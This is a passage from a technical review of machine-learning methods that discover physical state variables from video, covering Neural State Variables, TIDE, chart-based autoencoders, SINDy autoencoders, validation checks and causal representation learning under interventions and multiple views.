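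A vector field allows some of the analysis that physicists do with equations. The system is at rest wherever F̂(V) = 0. For the single pendulum, the double pendulum and a mass on a spring, the stable resting state found this way decoded to an image of the system hanging straight or sitting at its midpoint. That state need not appear in the training videos. Near it, F̂ can be approximated using its matrix of derivatives J, whose eigenvalues give the natural frequencies, the rates at which the system oscillates after a slight push.

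The method works without anyone knowing what V₁ and V₂ mean. If W is another set of variables related to V by a smooth invertible recoding, the derivative matrix for W is PJP⁻¹ for some matrix P, so it has the same eigenvalues as J. It therefore doesn't matter which smooth set of variables the network has found. The set must be smooth, though, because J does not exist for variables that jump.

| Oscillation | Calculated frequency (rad/s) | Estimated from video (± standard error) | Difference |
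|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 8.944 | 10.629 ± 1.267 | +19% |
| Single pendulum | 5.425 | 5.157 ± 0.290 | −5% |
| Double pendulum, fast mode | 14.007 | 16.149 ± 2.299 | +15% |
| Double pendulum, slow mode | 6.404 | 6.881 ± 0.871 | +7% |

The estimates are good enough to distinguish a slow oscillator from a fast one, but too rough to measure a spring accurately. All four lie within one and a half standard errors of the calculated values, but each standard error comes from only three training runs. The relative error is largest for the mass on a spring, the simplest of the systems.

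The fourth system is the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, which Huang and colleagues describe with three variables. When the flow is slow relative to the fluid's viscosity, the path of V converges to a fixed point, which represents a steady wake. When the flow is faster, the path first approaches a fixed point and then circles it, as the cylinder begins to shed vortices at regular intervals. This change is well known in fluid dynamics, and the variables capture it even though nobody defined them beforehand.

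Some jumps remain after smoothing. Before training F̂, Huang and colleagues discarded the recordings with the largest jumps from the training, validation and test sets. The results for the vector field therefore describe only recordings on which the smoothing worked. The approach also assumes that the system itself changes smoothly, and they leave colliding objects, whose velocities change instantly, to later work.

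Not knowing which learned variable is which limits how friction can be simulated. Huang and colleagues damp the motion by adding a term −γ(V − V₀), which pulls every variable towards the resting state V₀, and the decoded videos show the arm settling plausibly. Real friction, however, acts only on the velocity. Near the resting state, the added term makes the swings die away at the rate γ without changing their frequency ω, whereas friction with the same decay rate would lower the frequency to √(ω² − γ²). Adding real friction would require first finding the velocity among the learned variables.

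### Variables that people find natural

Zhang and colleagues try to get closer to textbook variables by asking what such variables have in common. They settle on three properties: the variables describe the system accurately, they obey simple equations, and they can be differentiated over time as often as one likes, except perhaps at isolated moments. Their network, TIDE, has a term in its loss for each:

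loss = (reconstruction loss) + (prediction loss) + λR.

The reconstruction loss is like SciNet's, with noisy latent numbers and a penalty for using them. For the prediction loss, a small three-layer network computes the next latent vector from the present one, and its small size serves as a proxy for simple equations. The term R adds up the sizes of the first- to fourth-order differences between successive latent vectors, with weights 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first-order difference is the discrete counterpart of velocity, the second of acceleration, and so on. To stop the network from reducing R by shrinking the latent variables, Zhang and colleagues rescale each one to a fixed range before computing the differences, while Huang and colleagues use the space-filling term for the same purpose.

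TIDE also runs in two stages, and it estimates the number of variables after the first. For the known systems, however, the second stage used the true number instead of the estimate. The second-stage networks have to rebuild both the images and the first stage's latent vector, so they need to keep information that matters for the images even if it makes up little of the latent vector.

The researchers compared TIDE with Neural State Variables in two ways. The first was mutual information, which measures how much knowing the learned variables reduces uncertainty about the textbook ones. Higher is better. For the second, a program searched for a formula that expresses each learned variable in terms of the textbook variables, using only sines, sums, differences and products. A lower error in the best formula means the learned variable is closer to a simple function of the textbook ones.

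| System | Mutual information, TIDE | Mutual information, Neural State Variables | Formula error, TIDE | Formula error, Neural State Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| Single pendulum | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| Double pendulum | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 1.35 ± 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2.05 ± 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.20 |

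TIDE's formula errors are about 17 to 70 times smaller, which is strong evidence that its variables are simpler functions of the textbook ones. The gain in mutual information is clear only for the two simplest systems. For the two double pendulums, it is smaller than the spread between runs, so the two methods seem to capture about the same amount of information there, with TIDE's in a simpler form. Zhang and colleagues also report that TIDE's variables are far smoother, scoring 1.13 against 177.78 on the single pendulum, but that score is R, which only TIDE was trained to minimise.

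Whether the variables are natural is another matter. The formula for the first one on the single pendulum is

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26.

This variable is explicit and contains only the angle, but no physicist would choose it. Zhang and colleagues concede that their variables may not match human ones, since the criteria do not single out the angle itself. Their evidence is also a comparison with textbook variables and includes no judgements from scientists shown the results. The preference makes the images worse too, as TIDE distorts the arms of the double pendulum and blurs the flames more than the older method does.

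### A point on a circle

The formula for z₀ uses sines of θ, so z₀ returns to its starting value after the arm makes a full turn. A variable proportional to θ would have to jump at some point on the circle. Even for this very simple system, no single variable can change continuously around the circle and also have a different value at every angle.

Consider a point that moves round a circle at a fixed speed. Its position determines everything that follows, so it has one state variable. Now let f(α) be any continuous numerical label for the position at angle α, and compare opposite positions by taking the difference

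d(α) = f(α + 180°) − f(α).

Half a turn later, the two positions have swapped, so d has the opposite sign. Because d changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and there two opposite positions have the same label. A decoder given that label cannot determine on which side of the circle to draw the point. So although the system has one state variable, no single number can label all its states both continuously and uniquely.

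In *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, Floryan and Graham (2022) show how easy this is to miss. They trained an autoencoder with one latent number on twenty evenly spaced points of a circle, and it reproduced all twenty almost perfectly. When they fed it 10,000 points from the whole circle, the output had a gap. Between two neighbouring training points, the encoder had to reuse all the latent values in reverse order, so the decoder returned points from the wrong part of the circle. More data or a larger network can narrow the gap but not close it.

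Iten and colleagues saw a mild form of the same problem with a qubit, a quantum system whose states form the surface of a sphere. Two latent numbers should have been enough, but a third improved the predictions slightly. They attribute the improvement to one of the qubit's coordinates being a cyclic angle.

The usual way to avoid a jump is to add a variable. Horizontal and vertical coordinates, for example, label a circle without a jump, though one of the two is redundant. Hassler Whitney proved that 2n continuous coordinates are always enough for a smooth n-dimensional set of states. A pendulum needs no extra variable, because its angle can set a point's direction from the centre of the circle and its velocity can set the distance. The same construction, used once for each arm, works for the double pendulum. The jumps in the Neural State Variables of pendulums therefore occur because the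 loss does not penalise them, not because topology requires them. This is why a smoothness term can remove so many.

When velocity is unavailable, Floryan and Graham keep the minimal number of variables but stop using a single labelling for all states. Their method covers the states of a system with overlapping charts, much as an atlas covers the globe with flat maps that overlap at the edges. It first sorts the data into clusters and extends each one to include some neighbouring points, so that the clusters overlap. Each cluster then gets its own chart, which is a small autoencoder, and its own network that predicts the next state in that chart's coordinates. When the state nears the edge of a chart, the program decodes it and encodes it again in the neighbouring chart. Two charts would be enough for the circle. With three charts and one variable in each, the model followed the point accurately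 for 25 laps.

They also ran Chen and colleagues' code on that team's own film of a spiral wave, using the second half, where the wave repeats exactly. A repeating motion is a closed loop, so its state has one dimension. The code predicted the wave almost perfectly with two variables, but with one the predicted images jumped abruptly. Using three charts with one variable each made the predictions nearly perfect again. The listed count of two is therefore one too high for the settled wave. The estimates near two probably reflect the earlier part of the film, before the wave had settled, because counting neighbours works locally and should give a dimension of one for a loop.

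Charts can help even when a single autoencoder has enough variables to represent the data. Floryan and Graham compared the two approaches on a harder example, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models unstable flame fronts, among other things. They used six charts of three variables each and a single autoencoder of six variables, which should be enough by Whitney's theorem. Both models had about the same number of adjustable parameters, but the single autoencoder's reconstruction error was about ten times as large, and its predicted motion came to rest while the true motion kept bursting irregularly.

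Good charts did not guarantee the right motion, though. Many of the six-chart models also fell into regular cycles, and Floryan and Graham present detailed results from one that did not. Charts also make the variables harder to interpret, because the same number means different things in different charts and each chart needs its own law of motion. So far, researchers choose the number of charts largely by trial and error.

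### Fitting coordinates and equations together

All the procedures so far leave the law of motion inside a network. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, make a readable equation part of the training. They build on SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which starts from a list of candidate terms such as 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and sin z₁. If Θ(z) stands for the values of all these terms, the equation of motion takes the form

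dz/dt = Θ(z) Ξ,

where Ξ is a table of coefficients and most of them should be zero. In the original SINDy, people supply the variables z. Champion and colleagues let an autoencoder compute z from the data and adjust the autoencoder and Ξ at the same time. The loss covers the reconstruction of the data, the rate of change of the latent variables, and the rate of change of the data that this implies after decoding, together with a penalty on the coefficients that drives unneeded ones to zero.

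The list of terms buys a short equation, and with it a reason to prefer one set of variables over another. A uniform rod of length L swinging as a pendulum obeys

dθ/dt = Ω,  dΩ/dt = −(3g/2L) sin θ,

which takes two terms from a list that includes sin z₁. For the recoded pair u = θ + τΩ and v = θ − τΩ, the equations contain sin((u + v)/2), which is not on the list, so only the first pair has a short equation in the allowed vocabulary. Even doubling the angle would spoil the match, so the list helps to fix the scale too.

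The drawback is that the list has to suit the system. If the list lacks the sine, the nearest cubic substitute for small angles is θ − θ³/6, which is about 7 per cent too small when the arm is horizontal and gives −2.0 instead of zero when the arm points straight up. Alternatively, the autoencoder could switch to the three variables sin θ, cos θ and Ω, whose equations contain nothing more complicated than a product of two variables. That description is exact, but it uses one more variable than the system needs. Which variables count as simplest therefore depends on which terms someone put on the list.

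Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both object to the approach because nobody knows which terms to include for an unfamiliar system. The objection is fair for a lava lamp, but weaker in much of mechanics, where a short list of polynomials and sines covers a great deal and a formula that fails visibly can be more useful than a network that fits. Zhang and colleagues themselves search for formulas built from sines and products, but only after training, when the choice of terms can no longer distort the variables.

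A second weakness is sensitivity to noise, because SINDy needs rates of change. At 60 frames per second, an error of a tenth of a degree in each measured angle becomes an error of about 8.5 degrees per second in the velocity. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) puts a Bayesian version of the sparse regression inside the autoencoder, drawing on earlier work in which such regression coped better with noisy and scarce data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates the noise from the signal while the model learns the coordinates and the equation.

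Researchers are still developing both sparse-equation autoencoders and the two-stage scheme, and neither has replaced the other. Zhang and colleagues presented work on the two-stage scheme at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, with Neural State Variables as the baseline to outperform. A researcher who can guess what kinds of terms the governing equation contains has reason to start with a sparse-equation autoencoder, while the two-stage scheme is the better starting point for someone who has only video of an unfamiliar system.

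## Checking that the variables describe the system

The second autoencoder learns to compress a latent vector of 64 numbers into four and then rebuild it. A low training error shows that four numbers are enough to rebuild the 64, but it does not directly show that those four describe a double pendulum. Chen and colleagues ran four further checks, and other researchers have since added their own.

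### Rollouts and the reject ratio

After a few steps of a rollout, the predicted arms often blur or bend, or the picture fades to plain background. Chen and colleagues count these failures with a conventional computer-vision program that finds the arms by colour and outline. A predicted frame fails if the program cannot extract physical variables, such as the angles of the arms, from it. The reject ratio at a given step is the share of rollouts, started from different states, whose frame fails at that step.

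They compare four prediction schemes. Two use the first network alone, with a latent vector of either 8,192 or 64 numbers:

X̂(t + dt) = g_D(g_E(X̂(t))),

where g_E is the encoder and g_D the decoder. Another scheme passes every step through the Neural State Variables, using the encoder h_E and decoder h_D of the second autoencoder:

X̂(t + dt) = g_D(h_D(h_E(g_E(X̂(t))))).

The hybrid scheme takes N steps without the Neural State Variables, then one step through them, and repeats the cycle.

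On the double pendulum and the elastic double pendulum, neither of the larger latent vectors gave stable long rollouts. The Neural State Variables gave the most stable rollouts but were less accurate over a single step. The hybrid kept much of the stability and was more accurate. On the double pendulum, any N from three to six worked about equally well. For systems with two variables, the larger latent vectors were also stable, so the check gives no reason to prefer the Neural State Variables there.

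Chen, Huang and colleagues explain the stability with a short proof in their appendix. It assumes that one step through the variables, starting from a real pair of frames, always produces a pair within some distance ε of a real one. It also assumes that every predicted pair, however distorted, has the same Neural State Variables as some real pair. The next prediction depends only on those variables, so it is identical to the prediction from that real pair. Every prediction therefore stays within ε of a real pair, however long the rollout. With a vector of 64 numbers, a rollout can drift into combinations that no real pair produces.

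The proof depends mostly on the assumption about distorted frames, which Chen and colleagues justify by dimension, since a four-dimensional set of states leaves no spare directions in a space of four numbers. But a set can have the full dimension without filling the space. For example, the states of a single pendulum might occupy only a disc in the plane of its two variables, and a distorted frame could still be mapped to a point outside that disc. The proof therefore offers a plausible explanation of the stability but doesn't guarantee it.

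Stable predictions can also be wrong. A network that returned the same sharp picture of a hanging pendulum for every input would satisfy both assumptions and have a reject ratio of zero. Huang explains in his slides that long-term accuracy requires both stability and accuracy over one step. The reject ratio measures only stability, so checking accuracy also requires comparing the predicted angles with the true ones.

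These rollouts also don't test whether the number of variables is exactly right. For the double pendulum, Chen and colleagues compare rollouts through 8,192, 64 and four variables, but try no other number close to four. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* argues that rounding a fractional estimate to an even number invites confirmation bias. Chen and colleagues could have tested their choice by also running rollouts through three, five and six variables.

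Pixel error, the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels, is easier to compute but can be lower for a blank picture than for a clear prediction that is slightly off. Chen and colleagues found that it stays roughly constant once the predictions have faded to background.

A blank frame can have a lower squared error than a sharp arm drawn in the wrong place. Suppose the arm covers A pixels and differs from the wall by c in brightness. A blank frame is wrong only where the arm should be, so its total squared error is Ac². A misplaced arm is wrong both where the arm should be and where it is drawn, except where the two overlap. If a fraction q of the arm overlaps the true position, the error is 2(1 − q)Ac², which is larger than the blank frame's whenever q is less than a half. For an arm ten times as long as it is wide, that happens once the angle is off by about six degrees.

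### When nobody knows what to measure

The reject ratio requires a program that can measure the system, which rules out the lava lamp and the fire. For such systems, Chen and colleagues train another small network, F̂_V, to predict the next Neural State Variables from the current ones. They then take two successive predictions from a rollout, encode both, and compute

M = ‖h_E(g_E(X̂(t + dt))) − F̂_V(h_E(g_E(X̂(t))))‖.

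This latent-dynamics error is the distance between the variables encoded from the later prediction and the values that F̂_V predicts from the earlier one. It is small when the rollout follows the law of motion that F̂_V learned from the film.

Where the reject ratio was available, Chen and colleagues compared the two measures across all four schemes and all prediction steps, and described the correlation as strong. On the systems without known variables, the error showed the same trend, and the larger latent vectors were often unstable.

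A test built from the variables cannot validate them by itself. If the encoder gave the same values for every image, F̂_V would learn to predict those values, and the error would be zero for every rollout, even one that had faded to plain background. The second autoencoder's training rules out this extreme case, because it could not reconstruct the latent vector from constant values. But the variables could still miss smaller details. For example, if the variables for a lava lamp left out the smallest blobs of wax, and those blobs had little effect on the rest, the blobs could vanish from a rollout without raising the error.

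The error also depends on how the variables are encoded. Doubling every variable, and adjusting F̂_V to match, doubles the error, so the error cannot be used to rank different sets of variables. Where the variables jump, two almost identical images can have very different values, so a harmless flaw in a predicted frame can register as a large departure from the dynamics. The comparison between schemes is also not neutral, because the rollouts through Neural State Variables use the same encoder that is later used to score them.

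The correlation with the reject ratio is better evidence, because the computer-vision program doesn't use the variables. But it comes from systems people can already measure. The error and the reject ratio also both tend to rise as a rollout deteriorates, so pooling all steps would produce some correlation even if the error were a crude indicator. For fire, the same error computed on real footage would be a useful baseline. If real flames also depart from F̂_V, a rollout that departs by the same amount is not necessarily wrong.

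Researchers who model recordings of neurons face a similar problem. *When predict can also explain* (2024) argues that models with nearly optimal predictions can still contain extraneous dynamics, and proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the true variables. The method takes all the models that predict well and tries to decode each one's latent variables from those of every other model. Dynamics peculiar to one model should be hard to decode from the others, which helps to identify the models with the least extraneous content.

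The equivalent test for Neural State Variables would be to train the whole pipeline several times and try to decode each run's variables from those of the other runs. Successful decoding would show that the runs preserve the same information, even if they encode it differently. That information might still not be about the pendulum, because every run could encode a drift in brightness.

### Occlusion, background changes and noise

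Chen and colleagues also disturb the starting frames of a rollout and measure the reject ratio of the frames that follow. They make these changes only after training. The occlusion test covers part of the picture with a randomly coloured square. The background test places the square so that it avoids the moving object. The noise test adds an independent random value to each pixel.

At a level of 1/64, the square covers 1/64 of the frame (16 × 16 pixels). Noise at the same level has a standard deviation of about four on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

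On both systems tested, the Neural State Variables gave the most robust rollouts for every type and level of disturbance. With the 8,192-number vector, a single step could produce a blurred image or plain background. With 64 numbers, the predictions sometimes recovered, but only after several unstable steps.

These results fit the appendix's explanation that a small set of variables forces a damaged image back towards one the system could have produced. But the recovered image may show the wrong state. If a square hides the lower arm, the network may draw a sharp arm in the wrong place, which will still count as a success under the reject ratio. Comparing the angles with those in an undisturbed rollout would reveal the mistake.

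The background test allows a more direct check of the variables. A square on the wall does not change the pendulum's state, so it should not change the Neural State Variables either. The reject ratio does not measure whether it does, because a rollout can remain recognisable even if the square shifts the encoded angle by twenty degrees.

### Recovering angles and velocities

The pendulums' true state is known, so the Neural State Variables can be compared with it. Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer network to calculate known physical quantities from the Neural State Variables, using 30 per cent of the labelled data. They repeated the regression with the same number of principal components from each of the larger latent vectors. The table gives the errors.

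| System and quantity | Neural State Variables | Components of the 8,192-number vector | Components of the 64-number vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, angle | 6.15° | 19.99° | 63.23° |
| Single pendulum, angular velocity | 43.45°/s | 134.68°/s | 252.00°/s |
| Double pendulum, first arm's angle | 10.32° | 29.23° | 16.87° |
| Double pendulum, second arm's angle | 10.17° | 45.74° | 16.89° |
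| Double pendulum, first arm's angular velocity | 88.01°/s | 163.67°/s | 196.52°/s |
| Double pendulum, second arm's angular velocity | 126.88°/s | 380.42°/s | 322.27°/s |

The Neural State Variables have the lowest error in every comparison, usually by a factor of two or three. For the elastic double pendulum, Chen and colleagues report errors of 7.85 degrees for the spring's angle and 14.11 degrees for the arm's, against 14.10 and 27.96 for the better of the two alternatives. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because they are linear combinations and the states lie on a curved surface within the latent vector. The comparison shows that nonlinear compression keeps more of the state than linear compression to the same size.

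The absolute errors are harder to judge. An error of 6.15 degrees is large compared with that of the first network, whose predicted frames place the single pendulum's arm within 0.22 degrees of its true angle. Either compressing to two numbers loses precision, or the regression network cannot follow the jumps in the variables. Running the same regression on the full latent vector would help decide between the two, but the published tables do not include this test.

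The earlier baseline, which copies the input, gives a rough estimate of the arm's average speed. Its angle error was 10.09 degrees, so if the predicted frames come two frames after the input, the arm moves at about 300 degrees per second on average. The regression error for velocity, 43.45 degrees per second, is about a seventh of that.

Successful regression shows that the variables together contain the information, but not that any one of them is the angle. The recoded pair u and v would pass this test perfectly, even though each mixes the angle with the velocity. A five-layer network can also undo much more complicated mixtures. Testing a single variable requires a stricter comparison, such as trying to predict the angle from that variable alone or looking for a simple formula that links the two. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a formula and found no combination of elementary functions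 of angle and velocity that captured the original variables.

*Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* instead plots the variables over one randomly chosen trajectory. For the single pendulum, the two original variables "appear entangled or redundant". Entanglement is plausible, but one trajectory cannot establish redundancy. A frictionless pendulum traces a single closed curve through its states, so even the angle and the angular velocity look closely related along it. The regression results are evidence against redundancy, because two copies of one number could hardly yield both quantities.

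The same plots show one variable following cos 2θ, more smoothly in the redesigned networks, which pair that variable with its rate of change. Resemblance to a familiar curve is weak evidence that a variable has physical meaning, and here an exact match would be a defect. Both cos 2θ and its rate of change stay the same when the angle and the velocity reverse sign together, so they would not determine which side the arm is on. The redesigned networks rebuild the latent vector closely, which suggests that their variable differs from cos 2θ somewhere.

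### Units and meaning

Kramer, an engineer at the University of California San Diego, wrote the commentary that *Nature Computational Science* published with the original work. He thought the framework would help close an important gap, but he cautioned that the discovered variables have no units and may not be physical variables such as pressure, temperature or velocity, so an expert must still work out what they mean. He hoped that later methods would learn a complete set of physical variables, with units, from video.

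Video alone can supply only some of those units. The frame rate gives the time between frames, and an angle needs no unit of length, so angular velocity can be measured in radians per second. The stretch of a spring can be measured only in pixels unless the picture contains something of known length. Mass is harder still to determine, because two frictionless pendulums of the same shape swing identically whatever they weigh. The regression network could estimate energy in joules only because its labels already included the mass.

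Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their outlook that the meaning of the variables is a problem. They suggest adding known physics to the training and leave translating the variables into human terms to future work. Zhang and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, partly address the problem by learning variables with explicit formulas. But those formulas are written in terms of the angle and the angular velocity, so they are only useful to someone who already knows the textbook variables. They don't help with a system like a lava lamp, which has no textbook variables.

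Huang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, instead look for physical properties that do not depend on what the variables are called. The natural frequencies they estimate have proper units because the frame rate fixes the time scale. In their learned vector field, the mass on a spring has the same period at every amplitude, while the pendulum's period grows with the size of the swing. Both results agree with mechanics, although neither was a training target.

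They also used smooth variables to separate regular from chaotic motion in 100 long recordings of the double pendulum. They divided the range of each variable into bins, so that the combinations of bins formed boxes, and measured how quickly each trajectory entered new boxes. Ten bins for each of four variables, for example, gives 10,000 boxes. A clustering program then split the recordings into two groups. In the group that entered new boxes faster, trajectories that started close together moved further apart, as expected in chaotic motion, and stayed further from the resting state. The same procedure missed some chaotic recordings when it used the original variables, probably because jumps in their values make the number of boxes visited a poor guide to the motion.

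The clustering program would have produced two groups from any data, so the evidence comes from differences between the groups that the program did not use. Huang and colleagues regard such analyses as a starting point that scientists must verify. Even so, the analyses partly resolve Kramer's objection, because a frequency or a resting position can be useful before anyone has named the variables behind it. The variables themselves still have no units.

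| Check | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reject ratio over rollouts | Predictions remain recognisable images of the system | Whether they show the right state, and whether the number of variables is exact |
| Latent-dynamics error | A rollout follows the dynamics learned in the variables | Whether the variables omit something |
| Occlusion, background and noise | Predictions stay recognisable after a disturbed start | Whether the disturbance changed the encoded state |
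| Regression on known quantities | The variables jointly contain those quantities | What each variable means, and whether the method works on unfamiliar systems |
| Periods, frequencies and chaos | The learned dynamics reproduce known behaviour | The names and units of the variables |

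## Using interventions to find causal variables

None of the checks on Neural State Variables can distinguish the pendulum's angle θ and velocity θ̇ from the recoded pair u = θ + τθ̇ and v = θ − τθ̇, because both pairs describe the film equally well. Tapping the arm gives us a reason to prefer the angle and velocity if we know that a tap changes only one variable. A short tap raises the velocity by δ before the arm has time to move, so the angle is unchanged at that instant. The same tap changes both recoded variables, raising u by τδ and lowering v by τδ.

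The argument depends on that knowledge. Without it, u and v could be the true variables, with every tap changing both at once, and no recording of taps could rule this out. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from images and other raw data, therefore combines extra data with assumptions about how the data arose. Its theorems establish which combinations make the variables identifiable.

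### Two Gaussian variables and a rotation

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that they are the true causal variables behind a set of images. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so a and b are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the mixing function f turns z₁ and z₂ into images. Another mixing function, which rotates a and b back and then applies f, produces the same images with the same frequencies, so more images would not help to choose between the two pairs of variables.

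Suppose an experimenter shifts z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ alone. Then a rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71, and b falls by the same amount. The centre of the data moves along only one axis in the true variables but along both in the rotated ones, so if we know the experimenter changed only one variable, we can rule out a and b as the true pair.

Recording the variables over time does not always remove the ambiguity. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, give the example of a ball moving in two dimensions. If both coordinates follow Gaussian distributions whose variances stay constant, any two perpendicular axes describe the ball's motion equally well. The same is true if an experimenter intervenes but always changes both coordinates together.

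### The impossibility results

When the mixing is linear, as when several microphones each record a weighted sum of several voices, independent sources can be recovered if they are not Gaussian. This is the classical result of independent component analysis. But a camera's mixing function is nonlinear, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that independence is not enough to identify the sources when the mixing can be any nonlinear function and the samples have no further structure.

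A short construction shows why. Take any two continuous measurements X₁ and X₂, however they came about, and define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Here y₁ is the rank of the first measurement among all its possible values, and y₂ is the rank of the second among the cases that share the same x₁. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other. Starting with X₂ instead of X₁ generally gives a different independent pair. Because independent variables can always be constructed this way, finding them does not show that a network has recovered the true ones.

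Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a sharper version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Their theorem assumes at least two independent underlying variables with a probability density, and a learner that sees only the resulting observations. Infinitely many invertible recodings of the variables then leave their joint distribution unchanged, even though every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables.

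The rotation also gives such a recoding for other distributions. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we convert each to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back, the new pair is also independent and evenly spread. But raising z₁ from 0.50 to 0.84 while holding z₂ at 0.50 changes both new variables, one from 0.50 to 0.76 and the other from 0.50 to 0.24.

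*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the problem would remain even with infinite data, but that the structure of real data may favour the true variables in practice. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible mixing function, but not one whose inductive biases suit both the network and the data.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the existing biases worked. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods that encourage independent latent variables. They ran each method at six penalty strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 random starts for each combination. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables.

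SciNet's penalty on informative latent numbers has the same form as the penalty in the β-VAE, one of the six methods. So although SciNet recovered stiffness and damping in those simulations, the penalty does not guarantee similar results elsewhere.

### A separate intervention on each variable

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes causal methods as combining an ordinary training task, such as reconstructing the input, with a constraint that ties the latent vector to the causal structure. The methods differ mostly in the data they need to make that constraint informative.

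Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, need one ordinary data set and, for each causal variable, at least one further set collected while something intervenes on that variable alone. Nobody has to know which variable each intervention changed, and nobody has to photograph the same scene before and after. The conditions on the system are stricter:

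- The images determine the causal variables, through a mixing function that is smooth but otherwise arbitrary.
- Each causal variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise, with no causal loops.
- Each intervention replaces the equation of one variable and leaves the others as they were.
- Every variable is the target of at least one intervention.

If each intervention is "perfect", meaning that it also cuts the variable off from its usual causes, the data determine every variable up to order and scale. They also determine the causal graph, which has arrows from causes to effects.

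Training turns this into a classification problem. A network h computes as many numbers from an image as there are causal variables. For each intervention i, the last layer combines them into a score,

gᵢ = αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ² + γᵢhᵢ + ⟨h, wᵢ⟩²,

which should be high for images from the intervened set and low for ordinary images. The terms in hᵢ describe the variable under its new equation. The last term is a squared weighted sum that describes its ordinary equation, including its usual causes. The Greek letters and the weights wᵢ are learned, and further penalties push the weights towards a graph with few arrows and no loops.

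In the example with two independent Gaussians, the best possible score is easy to calculate. When the intervention shifts z₁ by 1, the logarithm of the odds that an image came from the shifted set is

z₁ − ½.

A network that separates the two sets as well as possible must therefore compute z₁. In the rotated variables a and b, the same score is (a − b)/√2 − ½, which depends on both.

The reason z₂ needs its own intervention is less obvious. Suppose the experimenter shifts only z₁. A rival account could replace z₂ with c = z₁ + z₂ and treat z₁ as a cause of c. Shifting z₁ by 1 would then raise c by 1, as the rival account predicts, so both accounts fit both data sets. Drawing z₂ afresh, independently of z₁, rules out the rival account because c still varies with z₁, and a perfect intervention on c would have removed that dependence.

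The rival account can't be ruled out if an intervention might have changed only the noise in a variable and left its causes in place. Buchholz and colleagues prove that any causal graph fits the data when all the interventions are of this kind. When interventions weaken or alter the links between a variable and its causes without cutting them, the data determine the causal order of the variables but not the variables themselves.

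Holding a variable at one exact value is not enough for identifiability under general nonlinear mixing, so an experimenter should draw the value from a new distribution instead.

Buchholz and colleagues tested their method on images of balls whose coordinates were the causal variables, with random causal links between the coordinates. They measured recovery by the average correlation between true and learned variables, where 1 is perfect.

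| Balls | Causal variables | Correlation, contrastive method | Correlation, ordinary autoencoder | Wrong edges, contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 |

The method does much better than an autoencoder with no intervention data, but it needs many images. The ten-ball experiment used 25,000 for each of twenty interventions and another 500,000 without intervention. The simulation also closely matched the theory's assumptions, with Gaussian variables, linear links between them and no camera noise. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.285 for the same method on real photographs.

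### Several views of one scene

A second camera can replace some of the interventions. Suppose one camera films the pendulum and its shadow on the wall, while another films the arm but not the wall. Both recordings depend on the arm's angle and velocity, but only the first depends on the lamp's position. If that position varies between scenes, the information shared by the two recordings does not include it.

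Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, generalise this to any number of views, each depending on some of the underlying variables. The variables may be causally related in any way, as long as their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere. Each view must determine all the variables it depends on, through a smooth and smoothly invertible mixing function. Each view k has its own encoder gₖ, and training minimises

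Σ E‖gₖ(xₖ) − gₗ(xₗ)‖ − Σ H(gₖ(xₖ)),

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of views k and l, and the right-hand one over single views. The distance between the outputs makes the encoders agree, so they have to discard whatever only one view contains. Encoders that always gave the same output would agree perfectly, however, and the entropy H prevents this. It is largest when the outputs fill their allowed range evenly, so it does the same job as the space-filling term that Huang and colleagues use for smooth state variables.

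Training recovers the shared variables as a block. The encoder's output contains all the information about them and nothing else, but any smooth, invertible function of them would do equally well. For the pendulum, the method would separate the arm from the lamp but not the angle from the velocity, so u and v would again be as good as θ and θ̇.

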